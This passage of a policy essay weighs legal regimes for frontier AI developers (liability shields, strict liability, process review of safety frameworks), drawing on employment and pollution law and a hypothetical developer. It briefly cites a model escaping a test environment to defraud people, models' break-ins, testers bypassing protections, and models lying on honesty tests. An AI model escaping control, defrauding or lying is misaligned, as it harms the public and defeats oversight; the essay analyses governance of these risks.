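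When courts defer to directors, shareholders lose some claims they deserved to win, but in return they own companies that take profitable risks. Under SB 3444, victims would have lost deserving claims and received almost nothing in return. If courts judge fault badly, one alternative to shielding developers is to have somebody better qualified judge fault before any harm occurs. Another is to make developers pay regardless of fault.

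### Ball's certificates from private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a government commission that would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards for safety and security. A developer could choose one, undergo an annual audit and receive a certificate that it met a heightened standard of care. In exchange, it would be protected from tort claims (civil claims for wrongful injury) over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models.

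Ball accepts that tort law works reasonably well for many uses of AI, because courts can adapt it as real harms appear. But he objects to using it to govern how companies develop frontier models. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, noting that a person who loses money to a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He also thinks the usual test of whether a harm was foreseeable would not work, since people could use a machine with general intelligence for almost anything. Judges and juries with no special expertise would set the first standards in whatever cases happened to reach them, and one bad ruling could set American developers back by months. Ball also cites estimates that victims receive only about half of what defendants pay in tort cases, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs.

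The comparison with the telephone is the weakest part of this argument. Unlike a phone company, which carries a call without knowing what the caller will say, a developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and can often monitor what users ask for. Larch, for example, has its framework because it can do something about weapons requests.

Ball's protection is nonetheless much narrower than the Illinois shield. A developer would lose it by being reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, which is closer to Delaware's standard. The private body could also withdraw it if the developer stopped meeting the body's standards. The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball's example of such harm is an OpenAI model that escapes from a test environment and defrauds people online, which is similar to what happened to Hugging Face in July 2026.

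SB 3444 protected developers only when the harm was enormous, whereas Ball suggests that legislators could limit full protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. For larger incidents, a court could presume that the developer took reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise, or the developer could lose the protection altogether. The presumption would be quite like the business judgment rule, except that the developer would first have to satisfy an outside body.

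Private regulators that compete for customers may compete by being lenient. Ball answers that developers would have reason to avoid a lax regulator, because if the commission found it negligent and revoked its licence, every developer it had certified would lose protection. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. A commission might hesitate to revoke a licence if that would expose half the industry to suits, including careful developers. Transformer reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a bill for a voluntary pilot programme in which independent organisations would assess AI systems. The programme may provide some early evidence on whether private bodies can do this sort of work.

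Ball's scheme could also leave victims without compensation. He notes that the federal programme for people injured by vaccines delivers an estimated 85% of its money to victims, but his seven-step outline of his own proposal does not include a compensation fund. If a terrorist misused a certified model, the victims could sue the terrorist, who would probably have no money.

### Liability without fault

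The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, takes the second approach in its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. It treats developing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category in American law for activities that remain gravely risky even when done with reasonable care. The bill's stated aim is to put the cost on the companies that create the risk.

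It covers 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage can add up over twelve months, so a series of small accidents could count. If one developer builds on another's model, victims can recover the full amount from either, and the developers can divide the damages according to how much each contributed. Businesses that only use the model are exempt. A developer cannot shift the cost to them by contract or argue as a defense that the model acted autonomously. Victims of smaller harms keep their ordinary claims, so the threshold does not create the kind of abrupt cutoff found in SB 3444.

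Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide how likely the harm looked before the release, which is the question that hindsight distorts most. The negligence formula requires a court to answer it. Under strict liability, Larch would make that estimate itself, before it knew the outcome. In the earlier example, Larch's own estimate of 0.5% did not justify $10 million of extra testing, so it would skip the testing and pay the full $1 billion if the attack happened. Under negligence law, if Larch expected jurors to put the chance at 2%, it might do the testing just to protect itself in court.

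Larch would also have less reason to deceive itself. If the true chance was 2% and Larch wrote down 0.5% because that figure permitted the launch, it would have skipped worthwhile testing and would bear the cost of the mistake.

Hindsight bias could still affect other parts of the case. Victims would have to show that the model caused the harm, and jurors who know that the attackers used Larch's model may too readily assume that the attack would have failed with only a search engine. If a developer lets anyone download a model, the bill makes the developer liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" harm in the next five years, so the court would again have to judge what looked likely beforehand.

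The usual objection to strict liability is that it deters useful releases, because a developer would pay for all the harm but keep only part of the benefit. Suppose a new model is worth $3 billion in total, of which Larch keeps $400 million as profit. The model carries a 0.1% chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of harm, an average loss of $1 billion. Releasing it would benefit society by $2 billion on average. But if Larch had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to lose $600 million and would not release the model.

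In practice Larch could not pay $1 trillion. If the company is worth $200 billion, its expected bill is only $200 million, so it would go ahead. But the same limit would lead it to take too little care. A safeguard that halved the risk would save society $500 million on average but save Larch only $100 million. If the safeguard cost $150 million, Larch would have no financial reason to buy it, even under strict liability.

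Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer might charge Larch less for installing the safeguard. But the model bill does not require insurance, and developers might not find enough of it. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left makers of vaccines and aircraft, among others, unable to afford insurance and sometimes unable to get any. An insurer would be even less likely to cover $1 trillion. For harms that large, a regulator would need the power to require the safeguard before the release.

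## What happened when workplace and pollution law relied on internal procedures

Illinois's audits, Anthropic's Risk Reports and the outside auditors promised under the White House accord are all based on the assumption that better internal procedures lead to safer decisions. They are too new to show whether that is true, but two older areas of American law offer some evidence. Judges in employment cases have long treated a company's own procedures as a sign that it does not discriminate, and some states require factories to plan cuts in toxic pollution but not to make them.

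### How a harassment policy became a defence

Beth Ann Faragher worked as a lifeguard for the city of Boca Raton, Florida, between 1985 and 1990. Two supervisors repeatedly touched the women on the team and made lewd remarks. According to her complaint, one told her, "Date me or clean the toilets for a year." The city adopted a sexual harassment policy in 1986 but did not give it to the beach staff, and even the supervisors did not know about it.

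The Supreme Court ruled for Faragher on 26 June 1998 (opinion on FindLaw). It applied the same rule that day in *Burlington Industries, Inc. v. Ellerth* (1998), about an employee who had refused a supervisor's advances but suffered no tangible consequences at work. Under the rule, an employer is liable when a supervisor's harassment creates a hostile workplace. But if the supervisor has not sacked, demoted or similarly penalised the employee, the employer can escape liability by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures or otherwise avoid the harm. An unreasonable failure to use a complaints procedure will normally satisfy the second condition.

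The defence is harder on a company than the business judgment rule is. The employer has to prove that it took reasonable care, whereas a court presumes that directors were careful unless the plaintiff shows gross negligence. Boca Raton failed the test as a matter of law. The city had not given the lifeguards the policy or tried to monitor the supervisors, and the policy did not assure employees that they could complain without going through the person harassing them.

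Lower courts varied in how much they expected. A separate FindLaw article describes a 1998 case against Saks Fifth Avenue in which the judge called a policy with a complaints procedure "an important, if not dispositive, consideration", but other judges wanted more than a policy. Amlong, looking back after seven years in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton*, thought the defence had become a fair test that depended heavily on the facts of each case.

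### Judges who did not ask whether the procedure worked

Many judges gave employers credit for their procedures long before 1998. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analysed 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They took every fiftieth opinion from a legal database and replaced any that did not decide the merits of a discrimination claim. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how the judges treated 45 kinds of policies, offices and practices, such as grievance procedures, employee handbooks and plans for cutting staff.

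The researchers use "deference" more narrowly than company lawyers do. They say a judge defers when the judge treats a procedure as evidence that the employer did not discriminate, either without examining whether the procedure was adequate or despite strong evidence that it was not. If the judge examines its adequacy even briefly, they do not count the case as deference.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) gives examples of courts deferring to employers. In 1984 an appeal court counted it against a hospital worker that he had not used the grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". The court also accepted that the hospital had dismissed him as part of a staff reduction, although he was the only person to lose his job. In 2000 a New York court accepted a harassment policy that required an employee to complain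 first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing. The Supreme Court had held much the same flaw against the city of Boca Raton in 1998.

Other judges did examine whether employers followed their own policies. One woman won her case against a Mississippi power company that said it had refused her a promotion because of its policy against employing relatives. The court found that the company had often ignored the policy for men whose wives worked there, and that the promotion would not have broken the policy's terms.

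Judges deferred more often over time. Trial courts deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions during the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In the sample, appeal courts never deferred before 1980, but they did so in almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s. Across the whole period, judges deferred to about as many procedures as they examined.

Krieger and colleagues then compared who won. Their results imply that an employee who otherwise had a 50% chance of winning at least something would have had about a 25% chance if the judge deferred to one of the employer's procedures without examining it, and a 23% chance if the judge examined the procedure and found it adequate. An unexamined procedure therefore helped an employer nearly as much as one the judge had found adequate.

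This does not prove that deference caused employers to win. A judge who had already decided for the employer might have mentioned the grievance procedure only to support that decision. Krieger and colleagues concede that written opinions cannot rule this out, but they doubt it is the whole explanation, because deference was more strongly linked to employer wins in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. The link also held at a stage of the case where judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour. The study cannot show how many of these employers had discriminated, and some presumably deserved to win.

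Krieger and colleagues suspect that the judges often did not realise they were making an inference. They cite experiments by Kaiser and others in which white people and men judged hypothetical companies with diversity programmes to be fair to women and minorities, even when the facts showed that the companies had disadvantaged those groups.

The findings show how process review can fail more than whether it can work, because these judges skipped the questions a process reviewer should ask. By contrast, the Delaware court in *Van Gorkom* looked beyond the fact that Trans Union's board had met. But a director's good faith is as hard to observe as an employer's motives, and Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when they had to rule on something they could not observe and when the person suing lacked clout.

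### Cosmetic compliance and the ritual of audit

*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) examined internal compliance systems more broadly. In many fields, including securities, health care and environmental law, American law reduces or removes a company's liability if the company can show that its system is "effective". Krawiec found little evidence that such systems reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that they do not and may largely exist for appearance.

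Suppose a real compliance system costs $10 million a year and a cosmetic one costs $1 million. If a court cannot tell them apart, both provide the same legal protection, and a company that cares only about its liability will buy the cosmetic one. Fairness opinions raise a similar suspicion.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). As audits spread, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself. Organisations responded by making themselves easier to audit, which did not necessarily improve their work. Power called audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure outsiders while giving them little information about performance. An example would be an auditor who confirmed that Larch's head of testing had written an assessment before each release, but never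 opened the assessments.

One reply to Krawiec is that even a ritual can uncover a problem. Anthropic found a fourth break-in by its models because it was assembling files for METR, before METR had read them. A better reply is that Krawiec's argument depends on courts being unable to tell a working system from a cosmetic one. If researchers can measure which procedures change conduct, a court or regulator can ask for those procedures. Three years after Krawiec's article, three sociologists published the first systematic attempt to measure this for workplace diversity programmes.

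### Which programmes changed who became a manager

*Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. The researchers combined the workforce figures that employers must send the federal government each year with a survey of when each workplace had adopted any of seven kinds of programme. They estimated how the make-up of management changed after adoption, allowing for differences between workplaces, general trends over time and many other factors.

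The table gives the change in the odds that a manager came from each group. A dash means there was no clear effect.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee or task force | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |
| Networking groups | +8% | – | −9% |
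| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |

The first three programmes, which make a person or group responsible for progress, had the broadest benefits. Training and ratings, which try to change individual managers, did little overall, though both worked somewhat better in workplaces that had also made someone responsible.

The gains were small in absolute terms. A committee raised black women's share of management from 1.4% to 1.8% on average, or four more black women in every thousand managers. The most common programmes were also not the most effective. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces had diversity training, fewer than 20% had a committee and 11% had full-time diversity staff. A judge who treated common practice as evidence of good practice would have given credit for less effective programmes.

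Outside pressure also made a difference. Federal contractors had to write affirmative action plans and put someone in charge of them, but winning a contract did not by itself increase diversity. Federal officials reviewed about a third of the contractors in the sample, and the odds for white women and for black men each rose by about 8% after a review. After training, the odds for white women rose by 11% at contractors but fell by 9% at other employers.

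Gains also followed lawsuits, most clearly for white women, whose odds rose by 15%. But a large settlement does not guarantee that a company will stay out of court. Morgan Stanley paid $54 million to settle sex discrimination claims around the turn of the century, then lost another $46 million to a class action in 2007 (Dobbin and Kalev, 2016, *Why Diversity Programs Fail*).

Kalev and colleagues discuss an older result that bears directly on AI thresholds. The contractors' plans had to set numerical goals for hiring women and minorities, with timetables. Jonathan Leonard studied 3,091 contractors and found that the goals were wildly optimistic and that almost no employer met them. The goals still had positive effects on employment. A published number can evidently influence a company that misses it, at least when officials may check its progress.

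The main doubt about the 2006 study is whether the programmes caused the changes. An employer that sets up a committee may already have decided to promote more women. The researchers compared each workplace with itself over time, and got similar results when they looked only at employers that eventually adopted a given programme. These checks rule out the more obvious other explanations, but an employer's attitude could still have changed in the same year as its procedures.

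The study also did not test the grievance procedures and harassment policies that featured in many court opinions. Its closest measure was a count of formal personnel policies, such as written promotion guidelines and job descriptions. Each additional policy was associated with about 1.5% lower odds for black women and black men.

### Plans to cut pollution

Coglianese and Nash (2006) use the term "management-based" for strategies that try to change how a company manages a risk. One example is a chemical industry programme that requires managers to assess the risk of accidents, train staff and write an emergency plan, but specifies no safety technology or level of performance. Some states apply the same idea to toxic chemicals by requiring factories to review their production processes and develop their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk.

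Unlike SB 53, these laws do not require a plant to meet the goals it wrote, so they are a fairly close real-world parallel to letting Larch publish its limit of two without an automatic penalty for exceeding it.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, tested the effect of these state laws on manufacturing plants, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register where plants must report the chemicals they release. Plants that had to plan reduced their total releases by more pounds than other plants did. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical.

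A later working paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used differences in when states adopted such programmes and what features they included. It found strong evidence that the programmes can affect pollution, and that the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 had a significant effect on toxic releases. Releases also fell further in states that had set a statewide reduction goal, even though those states generally had no penalty for missing it. This resembles Leonard's result, but states that set such goals may also be pressing factories to cut releases in other ways.

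These results depend on the plants' own reports. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, closer monitoring can make reported releases go up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Suppose a plant releases 100 tonnes and reports 60. If inspectors start measuring, the plant might cut its releases to 80 tonnes and report all of them. Reported releases would then rise by a third, even though actual releases had fallen by a fifth.

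Figures that companies report voluntarily are less reliable than those the law requires. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite work by Kim and Lyon showing that companies were strategic in what they voluntarily told the US government about their greenhouse gas cuts, and that the reported cuts may have been only greenwash. Vidovic and Khanna therefore used the compulsory register to study a voluntary federal programme on toxic chemicals. Similarly, a reviewer has more reason to doubt what AI developers publish about their models by choice than what they publish because SB 53 requires it.

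### What the effective procedures had in common

In both fields, the procedures that worked were tied to a number that outsiders could see. Employers had to report on their workforces and plants had to report their releases, regardless of what was in their internal files. A grievance procedure produces no such number unless somebody counts the complaints and their outcomes. The hospital worker's case might have gone differently if the court had asked how many employees had used the procedure and how many had won.

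The same questions apply to the anonymous reporting channels that SB 53 requires. If nobody at Larch has used its channel in two years, the staff may have no worries, or they may think the channel is useless. A reviewer could ask them which is true. The reviewer could also find out how often the head of testing had asked for more time and how often the chief executive had agreed.

Making a named person or group responsible also seems to help, but the title alone is probably not enough. Krieger and colleagues describe employers that appointed equal opportunity managers but gave them no power to change anything. The diversity committees in the 2006 study typically brought together people from different departments to propose remedies and monitor progress. Under the White House accord, a board committee would meet to receive reports. That is a different role, so the diversity committees' success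 does not show that a board committee would succeed. Larch's head of testing would be closer to the successful model if she could delay a launch.

The third common feature is inspection. Federal reviews improved results for contractors when having a contract alone did not, and the pollution figures are reliable only to the extent that a regulator can check them. The evidence on inspection is weaker than the evidence on responsibility, because officials did not choose contractors for review at random and a company that expects a visit may improve its numbers without improving much else.

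Together, the studies count against the strongest reading of Krawiec and Power, that internal procedures are mostly for show. They also support Krawiec's complaint about the courts, because judges gave credit for procedures without checking for any of these features.

### Rare disasters are harder to count

Kalev and colleagues had more than 16,000 yearly observations of workplaces, each showing who the managers were. Pollution researchers can compare a plant's releases from one year to the next. Nobody will have comparable data on AI catastrophes, since collecting it would require many of them to happen.

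Suppose twelve developers each release four models a year, and each release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that a new procedure would halve that chance. Over ten years and 480 releases, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be about 62% without the procedure and about 79% with it. Because a clean record is the most likely outcome either way, ten years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence of whether the procedure worked, and a useless procedure could gain an excellent reputation in that time.

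Chemical accidents are a closer comparison to AI safety decisions than routine pollution is, because a plant can follow a poor accident plan for decades without an explosion, whereas a poor plan for reducing releases shows up in the next year's figures.

Developers can record how many agents run without monitoring, how long a broken safeguard goes unnoticed, how often outside testers get past the protections, and how quickly the company fixes what they find. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its screening for dangerous content is one such figure. But these figures are only proxies for the risk of a catastrophe, whereas a pound of toxic chemical released is part of the problem the law is trying to reduce. Larch could halve the time it takes to repair its filters and still release a model that it had badly misjudged in testing.

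The incentives differ as well. A factory required to study its processes may discover that it is wasting chemicals it paid for, so some of the cuts in its plan will save money. An employer that looks harder at whom it promotes may find good managers it had overlooked. Larch's chief executive already knows that three more weeks of testing would give a competitor three more weeks in the market, and writing a plan does not reduce that disadvantage.

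## How the standard of review changes what developers write

Trans Union's directors had never published a promise about how they would sell the company, so the court could not hold them to one. An AI developer, by contrast, writes the document that a regulator may later use to judge the developer, so how the regulator reads that document affects what the developer is willing to put in it.

### The cases side by side

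| Case | Whose conduct | Who bore the harm | What the reviewer examined | What ended deference | Minimum content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Van Gorkom* | Directors | Shareholders | How the board decided | Gross negligence | None |
| Boeing | Directors | Passengers, and the company financially | Whether safety news reached the board, and how the board responded | Bad faith | A good-faith attempt at a reporting system |
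| OpenAI's and Anthropic's boards | Directors | The public, if a release goes wrong | Whether a balancing decision was informed and disinterested | Ignorance, a conflict of interest, or a decision no sensible person would approve | None in Delaware's statute |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and SB 53 | The developer | No known victims | Whether conduct matched the framework | No deference on conduct | Ten topics, no level of safety |
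| Anthropic's voluntary policy | The developer | The public, if a risk report is wrong | Procedure, plus METR's check of the evidence | No legal deference to lose | None from outside |
| Illinois SB 3444 (stalled) | The developer | Victims of a catastrophe | Whether the developer published and followed a protocol | Intent, recklessness, or breaking the protocol before release | A list of topics |
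| Job discrimination suits | Employers | Employees | Often only whether a procedure existed | A judge who asked whether the procedure worked | Reasonable care, in some harassment cases |
| Pollution planning laws | Factories | Neighbours | The plan and the reported releases | No penalty for missing a goal | A plan with goals, plus compulsory data |

Courts developed the business judgment rule for cases where the people harmed are shareholders, who can sell their shares or vote out the decision-makers. The law is not consistently stricter when the harm falls on outsiders. SB 53 gives a developer no deference on conduct, while the Illinois bill would have shielded a developer that was merely careless.

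None of the AI rules sets a level of safety, and a developer can cover the listed topics in very general sentences. Delaware law also prescribes little content, but directors cannot weaken the standard that the court applies to them because they do not write it. Employers and factories do write their own policies and plans, and the most effective ones came with a figure that outsiders could check.

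### An exact promise and a loose one

In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Whether or not that argument was right, anyone could compare the two numbers and see that the release needed an explanation. A later xAI model lied 49% of the time, just inside the limit, which could reflect a real improvement or an effort to pass the test.

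In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. A breach is hard to prove because a higher score on one test may or may not be a "material" increase in performance.

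### A model of the drafting choice

Suppose Larch is choosing between a specific rule, such as its limit of two, and a vague one, such as "significantly help". There is a 20% chance that events will make the rule unwise to follow, in which case Larch will depart from it. If a reviewer then finds a breach, Larch loses 100 in fines, legal fees and embarrassment. The expected loss under each rule is the chance that Larch departs from it, times the chance that the reviewer then finds a breach, times 100.

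A text reviewer finds a breach in 80% of departures from the specific rule, because its numbers make departures easy to identify, but in only 5% of departures from the vague one. The expected loss is therefore 16 under the specific rule (0.2 × 0.8 × 100) and 1 under the vague one.

A process reviewer accepts a departure if Larch had good reasons and decided carefully. Under this standard, the specific rule's rate drops to 10% and its cost drops to 2. The gap between the two rules narrows from 15 to 1, but Larch still does slightly better with the vague rule. Process review removes most of the punishment for being specific but gives Larch no reason to write a specific rule.

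The order reverses if reviewers give vague rules no deference. Suppose the reviewer judges the release itself whenever the framework set no clear limit, and finds fault 30% of the time. The developer's expected loss under the vague rule is then 6.

| Type of review | Specific rule | Vague rule | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text review | 80% at fault, cost 16 | 5% at fault, cost 1 | Vague, by 15 |
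| Process review | 10% at fault, cost 2 | 5% at fault, cost 1 | Vague, by 1 |
| Process review, with no deference for vague rules | 10% at fault, cost 2 | 30% at fault, cost 6 | Specific, by 4 |

These percentages are invented, but the chance of departing from the rule and the cost of a breach are the same for both rules, so changing them makes the gap larger or smaller without reversing it. Which rule costs less depends only on how often the reviewer finds fault. In the last row, the specific rule costs less as long as the reviewer faults vague rules more than 10% of the time.

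Bigger fines would deter some real breaches, but under text review they would also give developers a stronger reason to avoid promises they could clearly break. If a breach costs 1,000 instead of 100, the vague rule's advantage grows from 15 to 150. If reviewers gave vague rules no deference, the same increase would raise the specific rule's advantage from 4 to 40.

Text review is somewhat less harsh than in the model, because Larch can sometimes change its rule in time. SB 53 allows this, and developers revise their frameworks often. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its voluntary policy between late February and early July 2026. If Larch could foresee half of its problems and amend the rule first, its average loss under the specific rule would be 8 instead of 16. Larch could also follow an unwise rule and accept the delay. If the delay meant a loss of 30, following the rule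 would be better than risking an 80% chance of losing 100, and the average loss under the specific rule would be 6. In both cases, the average loss would still be lower under the vague rule.

### When specificity stops paying

If the 100 in the model stands for SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, an advantage of 4 is worth $40,000. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion, about what Gallagher reports for Anthropic in spring 2026, takes in that much in about a minute. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) warns that the maximum may prove trivial for the companies the law covers. With penalties this small, legal review of either kind probably has little direct effect on drafting, although a public finding of breach could hurt more than the fine.

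A vague rule also leaves Larch free to respond to a competitor and spares it from publicly announcing that it has crossed its own line. If those benefits are worth more than 4, Larch will stay vague even when vague rules earn no deference. Specific rules can have other benefits too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding from interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers in nuclear security that thorough governance records can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. An AI developer might gain in the same way, but only if insurers can tell a good framework from one that is only well written.

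**Sham process.** So far Larch has departed from its rule only when following it was unwise. Suppose the rule is sound, and breaking it would bring in 30 from an earlier launch. Under text review Larch would expect to lose 80, so it obeys. A good process reviewer might fault 70% of such departures because the reasons were poor, and Larch would still obey. But if a staged meeting and a polished file usually satisfy the reviewer, only 10% of departures are faulted, and Larch breaks the rule to gain 30 at an expected loss of 10. The exact number would remain in its framework but no longer restrain it. The same file might also make a reviewer more lenient about vague rules, which would again reduce the expected loss from writing them.

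Larch could also publish a lax limit of ten. If there is only a 1% chance that it will ever want to exceed that limit, the rule costs 0.8 under text review, compared with 1 for the vague rule. A developer can therefore write a specific rule that commits it to almost nothing. None of the three kinds of review in the table prevents this, because they all start from whatever the developer wrote.

### What the scores of published frameworks can tell us

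In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave twelve frameworks scores ranging from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have promised much more by adopting commitments that others had already made.

Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies had published no framework and received a D- or an F. According to the index, thresholds were still rarely quantitative, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. The raters, criteria and companies differed from those in the 2025 scoring, so comparing the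 two years' grades cannot show whether frameworks improved.

Neither exercise can show that fear of liability makes frameworks vague. The 2025 scores cover documents written before SB 53 took effect, although companies may have anticipated it. The researchers scored Anthropic's voluntary policy, which California cannot enforce, instead of its compliance framework. Cohere scored lowest, and it is probably too small for SB 53's strictest duties to apply. If liability were the main cause of vagueness, we would expect the most exposed companies to have the weakest frameworks, but Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest. Those two companies also have more staff to write such documents, so their high scores do not rule out an effect of liability.

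Some of the vagueness may reflect ignorance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds common in aviation and nuclear power. Those industries can calculate probabilities from decades of data on accidents and component failures. A developer that does not know how to estimate the chance of a catastrophe would write vaguely even if nobody could sue it.

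Anthropic wrote both a compliance framework and a voluntary policy, which allows a closer comparison. According to the Future of Life Institute, the compliance framework describes large-scale harm with figures, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion of damage. These figures closely follow SB 53's definition. The voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" for more extreme outcomes. The statute gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable, and the compliance framework says that this "depends on the scale and probability of harm". Gallagher adds that the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. One company's documents cannot prove much, but they suggest that a developer will be exact in a legal document where the law supplies the number.

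### Conditions a developer should meet to earn deference

In return for deferring to a developer, a regulator should at least require a criterion that the developer stated before it knew the result. Larch would have to publish its limit of two along with the kind of trial, the comparison group and how it would treat the margin of error. Otherwise it could choose after the trial whether 1.8, 1.3 or 2.4 was the figure that counted. The regulator should apply the version of the framework in force when the trial began, since a framework can change between the trial and the release.

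A regulator can test whether a criterion is specific without deciding whether it is strict enough. It could give two outside evaluators the framework and a set of invented trial results, and ask which results cross the limit. They would probably agree if the criterion were "twice as many steps" and disagree if it were "significantly help". But a numerical limit is useful only if the developer runs the trial. The Future of Life Institute assessed companies' flagship models and found that no company had run trials measuring how much those models helped human users with dangerous tasks.

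The developer should also record its reasons before release. Kierans and colleagues recommend documenting each trade-off between risks and the rationale for it. They cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that its governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance continued. A record that contains only the case for release could hide similar overlooking, so it should also include the strongest evidence against release and the decision-maker's answer to it. For Larch, the record would cover the margin of error and the request for three more weeks.

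Independent challenge is harder to secure. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must let staff challenge decisions about risk, keep risk managers independent, and hire qualified outside evaluators for most new models. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release, which is longer than the three weeks Larch's chief executive refused to wait.

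Current practice often falls short of this. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute recommends removing that power. A milder rule would let them keep the power but lose the reviewer's deference whenever they used it, so they would have to justify the release on its merits. This would discourage them from ignoring the group.

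A developer should also lose deference if the person deciding had a serious conflict of interest or ignored a warning. The burden could then shift to the developer to show that the decision was sound, as in the Technicolor case, so losing deference need not mean automatic liability. Ignoring a warning has to mean more than rejecting it, because someone objects to almost every release. Larch's chief executive could refuse the three weeks and keep deference by answering the request in writing, with reasons that addressed the wide margin of error.

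These exceptions must be narrow or they will undo the incentive to be specific. Suppose that some of Larch's sensible departures in the model lose deference, and that the reviewer faults those 80% of the time instead of 10%. If more than about 29% of the sensible departures lose deference, the expected loss under the specific rule rises above 6 and Larch does better with the vague rule again. A bonus tied to the launch date and an unanswered written warning are clear enough to work as exceptions. "Inadequate attention to safety" is not clear enough, and hindsight bias would broaden it further after a disaster.

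### Do the conditions bring substance review back?

One objection is that these conditions let a reviewer judge the release while pretending to judge the process. To say that Larch ignored an important warning, a reviewer needs some view of what makes a warning important. Someone also has to decide whether the outside evaluators were competent and whether the chief executive's written answer was a real one.

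The objection is partly right, but Delaware courts already make judgments like these. They ask whether directors considered the material facts reasonably available to them, which requires deciding which facts were material. Deciding that a margin of error from 1.3 to 2.4 mattered is much easier than deciding whether the model was safe. A regulator could also settle some of these questions before release, for example by approving an evaluator or telling Larch that its criterion is too vague to earn deference.

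The objection is strongest against the last row of the model, where vague rules lead to a loss of 6 because a reviewer judges releases on their merits and finds fault with 30% of the departures. A reviewer that cannot judge releases competently may punish careful developers by mistake, or become reluctant to find fault and accept almost everything. In the second case, the rate at which it finds fault falls back towards 5%, and developers again benefit from vague rules. Process review can therefore encourage specific drafting only if it is backed by a credible review of substance. The alternative is for the law to prohibit vague frameworks.

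### Americans for Responsible Innovation's minimum standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in November 2025 that SB 53 would be inadequate as a national law. ARI pointed out that the law would allow a company to say, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from August 2026, proposes federal minimum standards instead. The standards would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. For each of five kinds of risk, including biological weapons and loss of control, a developer would have to explain in its framework how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. It would also have to say when it would notify the government and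 state its thresholds in terms of model behaviour or test results, so Larch could no longer write "significantly help" without specifying the behaviour or results that meet that threshold.

Government examiners would ask two separate questions: whether the developer followed its framework, and whether the framework met the federal minimum. Private firms might eventually help with the first question, but the government would always answer the second itself. It would also revise the standards on a fixed cycle, and no revision could reduce the public's margin of safety. Checking frameworks against a federal minimum would address the lax limit of ten, which a ban on vague wording alone would allow.

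Deciding whether a framework is good enough is a form of substance review, but it takes place before anyone knows the outcome and applies to every covered developer. The blueprint goes further by calling for development or deployment to halt when people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, until they resolve the dispute. That amounts to reviewing an individual release. It would also give great power to anyone who can raise a dispute, so the blueprint would need to specify whose objections can trigger a halt.

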